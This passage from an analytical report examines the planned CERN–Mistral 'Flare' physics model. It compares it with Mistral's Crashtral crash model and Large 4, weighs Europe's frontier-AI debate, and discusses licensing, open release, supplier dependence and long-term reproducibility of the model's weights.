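AB-UPT also works in the opposite direction from reconstruction, predicting the effect, airflow, from the cause, the shape of the car. *NeuralCFD* (Bleeker, Dorfer and colleagues, 2025), which describes a forerunner of AB-UPT, notes that 27 design parameters are enough to describe a wide range of ordinary cars, while the simulated flow can fill hundreds of millions of cells. Reconstruction starts with many signals and must find the few particles that caused them, and different sets of particles can leave nearly the same signals. Emmi's methods would transfer more directly to a fast detector simulation, which also works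 from cause to effect. That could help with CERN's plan to evaluate future detector designs, as long as the network also learned the randomness.

Physical laws are also harder to build into a model of particle collisions. *CarBench* describes a version of AB-UPT whose predicted vorticity, the local spin of the air, always has zero divergence. The nearest equivalent for a collision is that momentum at right angles to the beam must balance. But neutrinos escape undetected and the detector misses other particles, so a network that forced the measured momenta to balance would be wrong for some of the most interesting events.

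Training methods may carry over better than the network design. Bleeker and colleagues pretrained their network on flow simulations that took less compute but were less accurate. It then needed less than half as many accurate simulations to match a network trained from scratch. Flare's developers could likewise pretrain on fast simulation and fine-tune on full simulation, at least for inputs that fast simulation can provide.

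Even within engineering, it is uncertain whether training on one kind of physics helps with another. *SimpFlow* (2026) describes a network pretrained on simplified fluid flow, then fine-tuned to predict the stress in crashing cars. The table shows the network's relative error (lower is better).

| Crash simulations used for training | From scratch | Pretrained on fluid flow | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
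| 20 | 0.551 | 0.479 | −13.2% |
| 40 | 0.315 | 0.384 | +21.7% |
| 60 | 0.172 | 0.185 | +7.7% |
| 80 | 0.124 | 0.123 | −0.7% |

Pretraining clearly helped only with 20 simulations, when both networks were still too inaccurate to be useful. The results come from a single random starting point, so some of the variation could be chance. Brandstetter told Dotson that using one model across many engineering fields may be difficult. In May, Mistral had written that the same class of model transfers between fields once developers retrain or fine-tune it. Both can be true, because a network design can be useful in a new field even when the trained weights are not. Mistral seems likely to contribute designs and expertise to Flare, rather than weights trained on cars.

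### Crashtral, Mistral's first physics foundation model

In *Introducing Mistral Crash Dynamics*, Mistral presents Crashtral as its first physics foundation model. The 1.5-billion-parameter model predicts within seconds how a car deforms in a frontal crash, while conventional simulations take hours on hundreds or thousands of processor cores. Mistral has released only an early preview and promises to publish the weights in January 2027.

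The network groups the millions of points in a digital car into patches of neighbouring elements. *Mistral AI Releases Crashtral, a 1.5B Crash Simulation Foundation Model* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that each patch has at most 128 elements, which reduces about a million elements to about 10,000 tokens. Other tokens represent whole parts, such as a door, and the welds and bolts that join them. The network first predicts how each part moves as a rigid object, then how each patch bends, and finally how far each point moves.

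This hierarchy resembles the steps from hits to tracks to jets, and it would be a natural way to keep the number of tokens per collision manageable. But engineers know in advance which elements belong to the same part, whereas much of the task with a collision is working out which hits belong together.

Mistral pretrained Crashtral on about 40,000 simulated crashes of eight vehicles, from a set of about 55,000. Simulating the full set took 12 million core-hours, or about 218 per crash. At the ATLAS speeds given earlier, 218 core-hours would fully simulate about 9,000 collisions. Because each crash takes so much computing to simulate, Mistral's engineers have had to train a model to learn a lot from few examples. Flare's developers will have far more examples, so they should benefit less from this skill, except when they fine-tune for rare processes.

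| Test | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One pickup truck, 29 million parameters | average displacement error 7.80 mm | Razzaq |
| The same truck, 1.5 billion parameters | 7.11 mm | Razzaq |
| The same truck, best competing design at its largest size | 8.48 mm | Razzaq |
| A pickup truck absent from pretraining, without fine-tuning | 106.2 mm | Razzaq |
| That truck after fine-tuning on 100 simulations | 16.9 mm | Razzaq |

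Crashtral also predicted a measure of the load on the occupants with an average error of 0.56 g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Mistral advertises "millimeter-scale accuracy", which fairly describes the results for familiar vehicles. For the unfamiliar truck, the error was more than 10 centimetres until the developers fine-tuned the model. Making the network about 50 times larger reduced the error on the single truck by only 9%. According to Razzaq, a general model can beat specialist models trained on one vehicle each, but whether it does depends on its scale.

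These results are encouraging for the idea behind Flare, since one pretrained network learned to handle several vehicles and adapted to a new one with limited data. *Mistral Unveils Crashtral, a Physics AI That Simulates Car Crashes in Seconds* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the network needed 44 simulations for an unfamiliar truck, compared with 108 for a single-vehicle network. The truck result is also consistent with what physicists found with learned particle flow, that a network may be almost useless on a new detector before fine-tuning.

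Crashtral leaves other parts of the plan untested. All its training crashes were head-on impacts with a rigid wall at 56 kilometres per hour, so they varied much less than LHC collisions do. Its reported errors measure differences from conventional simulations, not from real crashes. Flare's developers will have to address the gap between simulation and reality from the start. They will also work with far more data. Counting each car once at 10,000 tokens, 40,000 crashes come to 400 million tokens, while Pierini expects Flare to use between 1 trillion and 10 trillion. Mistral's experience at that scale comes from its language models.

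Mistral already works with partners that have their own simulations. BMW Group, for example, is combining more than a petabyte of crash simulation data with Mistral's experience in training models. CERN could work with Mistral in much the same way, while keeping the detector expertise in-house.

### Mistral Large 4 and the distance to American companies

Mistral signed the CERN agreement during its largest language-model launch of the year. Lausson (2026) reports in *Mistral Large 4 est disponible en poids ouverts* that Mistral unveiled Mistral Large 4 on 6 October, signed with CERN on 15 October, and published the model's weights on 29 October. Large 4 has a trillion parameters, almost 400 times the 2.6 billion that the ATLAS scaling results suggest for Flare.

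Mistral presented Large 4 as one of the leading open-weight models, a weaker claim than matching the best closed models. Saillofest (2026), in *Avec son nouveau modèle, Mistral place la France au troisième rang mondial*, ranks France third in AI, behind the United States and China, but finds the technical side less impressive than the publicity. The ranking compares countries, so several American and Chinese models could be ahead of Large 4.

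On 8 October, Arthur Mensch, Mistral's co-founder and chief executive, said on French radio that the company was only "a few months" from catching up with its American competitors, as Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026) reports. According to Rakt's *Adieu ChatGPT et Claude* (2026), he also said that Mistral's AI would soon produce the same mathematical results as OpenAI's. Those results now include the Yang–Mills proof.

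A mid-September Mozilla report put open models 4.4 months behind the closed frontier, according to Baba Aissa (2026), in *La course aux modèles les plus puissants s'intensifie*. If Large 4 is level with the best open models, Mensch's "few months" is a reasonable description of the gap. But the comparison is rough, because Mozilla published its estimate before Large 4 appeared and the best open models may not be Mistral's.

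Mistral would also have to make up more than the current gap, because the leaders keep improving. To close a 4.4-month gap in six months, it would need to make 10.4 months' worth of progress in that time, about 1.7 times the leaders' pace. Mensch's forecast therefore depends on Mistral speeding up a great deal. The company raised €3 billion in September and plans to increase its computing capacity sixfold within a year, but its competitors are expanding too.

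### Mensch's argument

On the day of the CERN signing, Mensch published an essay on LinkedIn entitled "Build or surrender". Constantin (2026), in *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*, summarises his case against leaving frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose ones, to the United States and China:

- The owner of a closed model decides its price, what customers may use it for, and which versions stay available.
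- Europe accepted this kind of dependence with the internet, and now pays American cloud and software providers more than €260 billion a year.
- AI will repeat this on a larger scale, so Europe must build frontier models itself or accept "a regime of economic dependence unprecedented in the history of civilizations".

On 20 October, Mensch said on a talk show that European companies would get only "leftovers" if they built applications on foreign models, and that Europe would have a "big trade balance problem". In May, he had told a French parliamentary inquiry that Europe had about two years to secure a meaningful share of AI's economic value, according to French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI CEO Mensch to French Lawmakers*.

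His argument about closed models is the strongest part of his case, and recent events support it. *Europe cannot rent its way to AI sovereignty*, an investor's essay from Air Street Press, describes how the US government ordered the American company Anthropic in June 2026 to switch off its most capable model for all foreign nationals. A customer can therefore lose access to a closed model even when its owner wants to keep selling it.

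The figure of €260 billion is less convincing. It covers cloud services and software in general, and Europe would still pay most of that bill if it had its own frontier model. Mensch's company would also receive much of the investment he is calling for. His forecasts may still be right, but they need support from people who do not stand to gain.

Mensch's argument is mainly about trade and political dependence, but it also applies to science. Physicists can reproduce an analysis that used a model only if they still have the same version of it, and a company can withdraw a closed model. With open weights, a laboratory can keep its own copy, run it without asking anyone, and examine how it behaves. This is a good argument for open models in research, whichever country they come from.

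Scientists want open models so that others can check their work, but they need the training data and code as well as the weights to repeat the training or find out where an error came from. Mistral's customers, including car makers, often want open models partly to keep their own work private. Neil Ashton, Mistral's vice-president of computational engineering, told Dotson that engineering companies are very protective of their data. They can run Crashtral on their own computers and fine-tune it without showing their designs to anyone.

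### The case for leaving the race

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, is the most prominent supporter of a different strategy. In her annual policy speech in September, she argued that Europeans can gain the most from a technology without developing its most advanced form. Max Junestrand, who runs the Swedish legal AI company Legora, considers it very unrealistic to start a competitive frontier laboratory now. He wants European governments and companies to spend their money on putting AI to use. Both views appear in 观察者网's *冯德莱恩想放弃追赶中美，欧盟企业不干了* (2026), a Chinese account of a Politico report.

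Cost is the main practical reason. Frontier models need enormous computing power to train, and more to serve users. If Europe spent tens of billions of euros and still came third, its companies might choose the better foreign models. The same money could help hospitals, factories and public offices use existing models.

In *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, the writer Jo Caudron compares the competition for the most powerful model to a sprint, and wants Europe to run a marathon towards useful adoption instead. He rejects the fear that another power could use superior AI to dominate Europe, because he thinks no superpower could use such a weapon without bringing down the whole world order.

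That may be true of an all-out attack, but a superpower can also use its control of AI in more limited ways. The American order in June cut off foreign users without any such collapse. Caudron mentions the cut-off, but it supports Mensch's argument better than his own.

Jarek Kutylowski, chief executive of the German translation company DeepL, responded to the economic case by telling Politico that software companies now spend part of their budgets on AI models instead of engineers' salaries. If the models are American, that money leaves Europe. How much leaves depends on prices. If several companies offer similar models, competition should keep prices down and most of the benefit would stay with the users, as von der Leyen hopes, but if only one or two models are good enough, their owners can charge much more.

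Others argue that Europe has not tried hard enough. In The54's open letter *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026), dated 15 October, 59 leaders from science, technology and business call for more investment. The European Union is now negotiating its budget for 2028–2034, and they warn that anything left out will not exist before 2035. The Commission did launch a €30 billion plan in July for seven AI computing centres, according to 观察者网, which also reports that a group led by the Italian company Domyn is training a frontier model for all the official EU languages.

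Open models offer a middle way that both sides tend to understate. If they stay four or five months behind the best closed models, a European company can download a nearly current model that no foreign government can switch off. For most uses, a delay of a few months matters less than losing access, which weakens the claim that Europe has to match the leaders. But this option lasts only while someone keeps publishing strong models, and European users cannot count on American or Chinese companies to do so forever. A European developer that stays close to the frontier and releases its weights would be valuable even if it never caught up.

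### Which side Flare supports

Flare fits the case for specialisation in one respect. Europe has the LHC, its detectors and the physicists who understand them, which money cannot quickly buy elsewhere. A network of a few billion parameters may be enough to use this advantage, at a small fraction of the cost of a frontier language model. Mistral partly accepts this reasoning. In May it wrote that "physics deserves its own frontier AI models", applying "frontier" to the best models in a field as well as to the most powerful general ones.

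But Flare differs from the kind of project that von der Leyen and Junestrand described, because CERN and Mistral want to build a new model from the ground up rather than an application that runs on an American one. If they succeed, they will show that Europe can create valuable AI without leading in general models, but not that it can safely rely on foreign companies for those models.

Mensch could argue that only a company with frontier experience can train a model as large as Flare. This is plausible for a model that uses trillions of tokens, since Mistral has the engineers and has solved similar problems with language models. The evidence so far is mixed. ATLAS trained a tagger on 7.7 billion jets without Mistral, and Emmi developed AB-UPT before it joined Mistral. A fair test would be whether Mistral helps CERN train a better model, or train it faster, than physicists could alone with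 a comparable computing budget.

His warning about dependence is more relevant to the software around Flare. Most of the agents that have analysed collider data ran on American models such as Claude, Gemini and GPT. If a laboratory lost access to one of these models, Flare could not replace it. European physicists would need a general model they can keep using, and an open one such as Mistral Large 4 could be good enough even if it stays some months behind the American ones.

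## Who may use the data, the model and the results

Neither CERN nor Mistral has published terms for Flare, so it is unclear who would own the trained weights, what licence they would carry, whether either partner could build a similar model with someone else, and which data Mistral's engineers may use. Enrica Porcari, CERN's chief information officer, came closest to a promise in CERN's October release, when she said the partnership would advance AI capabilities "that can serve the whole physics community and be shared".

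In that wording, "capabilities" could mean the weights, published methods or a service that CERN runs, and Porcari did not say with whom the partners would share them. Some press reports made her statement sound firmer. Inside IT wrote in German that the partners could share the capabilities with the physics community, and NEWSru.co.il wrote that the system should be available to all scientists. Johannes Brandstetter, who spoke for Mistral in the release, did not mention sharing.

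Partners usually settle such terms in a later contract, so it is not a bad sign that the statement of intent lacks them. For now, CERN's existing rules and Mistral's earlier licences are the best guide to what the terms might be.

### The rules CERN already has

CERN's founding Convention of 1953 obliges the laboratory to publish the results of its experimental and theoretical work, or to make them generally available in some other way. This duty does not bind Mistral. It is debatable whether the weights of a neural network count as a result, and a detailed paper about Flare might be enough. CERN also holds patents and licenses some of its technology to companies, so in practice the duty has not meant giving away every tool.

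The open data policy, which the four main LHC experiments endorsed in 2020, is more specific. It sorts data into four levels:

| Level | Content | Public access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | published results and the numbers behind them | with the paper |
| 2 | simplified data for teaching | selected samples |
| 3 | reconstructed collisions and matching simulation, with software to read them | from about five years after a data-taking period; everything by the time the collaboration closes |
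| 4 | raw detector signals | no general release |

The experiments release their level 3 data under CC0, a waiver that lets anyone use the data for any purpose, including commercial ones. Mistral could therefore train a model on the public CMS and ATLAS data today without asking CERN. The first releases of data from Run 3, which ended in June 2026, should come around 2031.

This policy covers data but not neural networks. Flare could still affect how useful the public data are. If an experiment reconstructed its collisions with Flare and Flare's weights stayed private, outsiders could read the resulting list of particles but could not repeat the reconstruction.

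CERN's open science policy of 2022 also covers software and hardware, and encourages researchers to publish both openly. In its AI strategy for 2026–2030, CERN promises to "favour" open science and open-source release of software and datasets "while protecting critical assets and data". The strategy does not define "critical", so CERN could cite that sentence to justify either publishing Flare or keeping it private. Porcari's view matters because the strategy makes the chief information officer responsible for coordinating its implementation. European Union rules are unlikely to settle the question because CERN, as an intergovernmental organisation, is not subject to them.

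### Why CERN cannot hand over everything

ATLAS and CMS, two collaborations at the LHC, each decide who may use their own unreleased collision data and simulation. Each collaboration has thousands of scientists from well over a hundred institutes. CERN runs the accelerator and is a member of both collaborations, but it makes these decisions jointly with the other members. The members' names appear together on the results.

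CERN's AI strategy keeps this division. Under its principle of "freedom in a framework", the experiments remain responsible for their scientific direction and for how they use AI. CERN's management can offer Mistral its own staff and computers, but it would need the agreement of ATLAS or CMS to share that experiment's unreleased simulation with Mistral's engineers.

Flare's developers could work for a while without permission from any experiment. They could build a first jet model from public simulation, or simulate new collisions themselves, because ATLAS and CMS have published much of their software. They could also use a generic detector like the one in ColliderML. But a model of the whole reconstruction chain needs detailed simulation of a real detector, and the people who know where that simulation is inaccurate work in the collaborations. If the developers also wanted to pretrain on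 recent real collisions, as Wuchterl proposed for CMS, they would have to ask the experiment.

ATLAS and CMS have considerable bargaining power because Flare is of little use unless at least one of them calibrates and adopts it. They could insist that the weights be published as a condition of doing so.

### Five parts that can be open or closed

Companies often call a model "open" when they have released only its weights. A full release has five parts, and a university group needs each for a different purpose. One of these parts, the recipe, is the complete list of training choices, such as the mixture of collision types, the order of the training stages and the settings for each stage.

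| Part | What a university group could do with it | What it could not do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | understand the design and judge the reported tests | know what the developers intended and where they found weaknesses |
| Code | train a small version on its own data | check that the software matches the paper |
| Weights | run Flare on its own computers, fine-tune it and search it for errors | use the pretrained model, except through someone else's service |
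| Training data | look for wrong labels, and test a rival network on the same events | tell whether an error comes from the network or from the simulation |
| Recipe | repeat the training with one choice changed | reproduce the training, even with the code and data |

Most groups would benefit most from having Flare's weights. Suppose a group is looking for a rare decay and has only 10,000 simulated examples. With the weights, it could fine-tune Flare and get the kind of improvement that EveNet showed on small samples. If Mistral offered Flare only as an online service, the group would be limited to the outputs and fine-tuning options the company provided, and it might also need its collaboration's permission to send unreleased data to the company's servers. *Mistral releases open weights for Mistral Large 4* (Dotson, 2026) points out that open weights let users keep sensitive data behind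 their own firewall.

Whether a group could run Flare depends on the model's size. With 2.6 billion parameters, Flare would fit on one good graphics card. A model as large as GPT-3 would take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter and need at least five H100 chips. The standard version of Mistral Large 4 needs eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, according to *Mistral Large 4* (Cornelißen, 2026).

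Few groups could afford to retrain Flare from the data and recipe. The lower of the earlier estimates, 108,000 H100 hours, would cost about $216,000 at $2 an hour, not counting failed attempts. A large laboratory or a group of universities could pay that, and everyone else would benefit from an independent check.

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires more than published weights for an AI model to count as open source. According to IntuitionLabs' *Open weight AI model licenses*, developers must also describe the training data in enough detail that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". Flare could meet this requirement more easily than a language model, because simulated collisions contain no personal information and no copyrighted books or articles, which are two common reasons for keeping training data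 private.

The developers could publish the simulation software, its settings and the starting values for its random numbers instead of publishing every event, because detailed events are probably cheaper to simulate again than to store. Others could then simulate the events themselves, but only as long as the old software still runs.

### What Mistral's earlier licences suggest

Mistral has released models on very different terms. In December 2025, it published Large 3, a language model, under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that permits commercial use. Large 4, released ten months later, has a more restrictive licence. Cornelißen explains that anyone may use, change, retrain and pass on the model, but a company that sells access to hosted models needs a separate agreement with Mistral for any commercial use. Mistral's *Modified MIT License* (2025) instead excludes anyone whose employer has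 a monthly revenue above $20 million. An older Mistral Large had a research licence, according to Mistral's *Model weights*.

Applied to Flare, the four licences would have roughly these effects:

| Licence | University research | A start-up's detector-design software | A cloud company selling access to Flare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Large 4 licence | allowed | allowed, if customers cannot use the model freely | needs a separate agreement |
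| Modified MIT | doubtful for large universities | allowed up to the revenue limit | allowed up to the revenue limit |
| Research licence | allowed | needs a separate agreement | needs a separate agreement |

The revenue limit would suit particle physics badly. Twenty million dollars a month is $240 million a year. Many research universities exceed that, and CERN's budget is more than a billion Swiss francs. It is unclear whether public funding counts as revenue. If it does, some members of ATLAS could use Flare and others could not, even though they work on the same analyses.

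The Large 4 licence would cause fewer problems. Most LHC computing takes place at laboratories and universities, which do not sell access to models. If an experiment hired a cloud company to provide Flare as a ready-made service, that company would need Mistral's agreement, which could raise the price or limit the choice of provider. Cornelißen also notes that the licence does not specify how much control customers must have over a model's inputs before a product counts as hosting. A company that let physicists submit their own collision data would probably want to ask Mistral first.

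Large 3 has a generous licence but is not fully open. The European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* entry lists no information about the data used for pretraining or fine-tuning. On the index's website, Liesenfeld (2025) accused Mistral of "open-washing" for calling the model open source when it had released only the weights. He argues that nobody can properly evaluate the model's performance without documentation of its data. Missing documentation would be a serious problem for Flare, because physicists need to know which simulation it learned from before they can estimate its errors.

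Mistral's record gives some reason for optimism. When it released the Large 4 weights, Mistral said it was committed to publishing its models openly, and it has promised to release Crashtral's weights. Its *Physics AI research* page links to public code for several methods by the former Emmi team, including AB-UPT. But an open version of a model does not guarantee that the next one will be open. In 2025, Mistral listed Codestral, its model for writing software, as downloadable under a non-production licence. A year later, rgb.ir's *What Mistral AI builds* listed Codestral among the products without published weights.

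### What other public partnerships have done

CERN has worked with technology companies through its openlab programme since 2001. Companies provide equipment, money or engineers, and CERN tests their technology under unusually demanding conditions. The companies keep their products. Flare is more complicated because the partners would create the product together, using simulation methods that physicists developed over decades and training methods that Mistral partly developed for its customers. Openlab is therefore a good precedent for sharing the work, but it gives little guidance on who should own the result.

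A closer precedent is Surya, a model that NASA and IBM built to forecast solar flares. It has 366 million parameters and was trained on nine years of images from a NASA satellite. The partners published the model, its training data and a set of tests, according to Particle.news' *NASA and IBM Release Surya, Open-Source AI for Two-Hour Solar Flare Forecasts*. A public agency and a company can evidently release all three and still both find the project worthwhile. But IBM mainly sells other products, while Mistral has just started a business in physics models and may see more risk in releasing its work.

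hpc-ch's *A language model built for the public good* describes Swiss universities' plan to publish the code and weights of a public language model and make its training data reproducible. Mistral would almost certainly help its competitors if it did the same with its own language models, but a collision model competes with few of its products.

### Public research and private profit

European taxpayers pay for most of CERN's work, and Mistral would benefit from it. The company would gain experience with an unusually difficult kind of data, access to physicists who test models rigorously, and a famous partner. Nikhef says the agreement should benefit both sides.

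Mistral's use of the public data is hard to object to, because every other company can use them too. CERN's AI strategy also includes applications in industry and support for start-ups among its aims, as a return on its member states' investment, so CERN would probably count it as a success if Mistral's engineers learned something there that helped a European car maker.

The objection is much stronger if Mistral gets something its competitors cannot. CERN's strategy calls for "balanced industrial participation", and companies in other member states could reasonably complain if one French firm had exclusive access to detailed simulation or to the experiments' experts. CERN could largely address this complaint by publishing whatever simulation it gives Mistral, or offering it to others on the same terms.

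Mistral probably has more commercial interest in the methods behind Flare than in its weights. A car maker has no use for a network that recognises b-jets, but it might pay for a better way to train a network on billions of examples. Mistral already sells this kind of expertise through its Forge platform, which lets customers train models on their own data. The European Space Agency is one such customer, according to Particle.news' *Mistral Launches Forge to Let Enterprises Build Domain-Trained AI Models*.

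This makes a partial release quite likely, with open weights but a private recipe. Physicists could then use and fine-tune Flare, but they could not easily find out why it makes a certain mistake or build the next version themselves. A partial release would be reasonable for the jet phase, where good alternatives exist, but physicists should insist on the recipe as well for a model that reconstructs every collision in an experiment.

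### Dependence on one supplier

CERN has already had trouble with a supplier's terms. In 2019, Microsoft stopped treating CERN as an academic institution, which raised its licence fees more than tenfold. CERN had begun looking for alternatives, but replacing software that thousands of people use every day takes years.

Open weights would protect CERN against part of this risk. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that Mistral pitches Large 4 to businesses that worry about losing access to closed AI. CERN could fairly ask for the same protection.

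Flare would need further training whenever the detectors changed. If only Mistral's engineers knew how to do this, CERN would still depend on them, even with a copy of the weights. In its strategy, CERN calls computing hardware and energy "critical dependencies", but it does not discuss dependence on a company that supplies models. It does list long-term maintainability and total cost among its criteria for funding AI projects, which would be a good basis for raising the issue with Mistral.

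Under the strategy, AI would also "replace, simplify, or retire" existing approaches where appropriate. This saves money, but conventional reconstruction software needs people to maintain it and adapt it to new detectors. If they moved to other work, the experiments would lose it as a fallback within a few years. CERN could limit the risk by keeping the older software working until its own staff had trained at least a small version of Flare without Mistral's help.

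Physicists may also come to depend on Mistral in other ways. The Nikhef institute plans to introduce Mistral's system soon. This dependence matters less, because general-purpose language models are easier to replace than a model built into the reconstruction chain, but a laboratory that used one company for both would have less bargaining power.

### Repeating an analysis in twenty years

Particle physicists sometimes return to very old data. In 2026, for example, AI agents reanalysed ALEPH collisions from a collider that shut down in 2000. In the 2050s, someone may want to check a result from Flare, and Mistral may no longer exist by then.

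This requires the original weights. Retraining the network with the same data and recipe would probably not produce exactly the same weights, because training involves random choices and small rounding differences that depend on the hardware. The retrained network, like any new version, could select different events.

Even with the original weights, a new processor could change a few results. Suppose an analysis accepts jets with a b-jet probability of at least 0.7, and one jet scores 0.7000001. A processor that rounds differently might give 0.6999999, and the analysis would then reject the jet. Physicists could check that such differences stay negligible by storing a few thousand reference events with Flare's original outputs, then running the events again on the new machine and comparing the results.

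The weights, code, calibrations and reference events would take up little space, so storing them would be easier than securing the legal rights to them. CERN would need a permanent right to keep these files, convert them to new formats and give them to other scientists, even if another company bought Mistral. The partners could most easily agree on that right before training begins, while CERN can still choose another partner.
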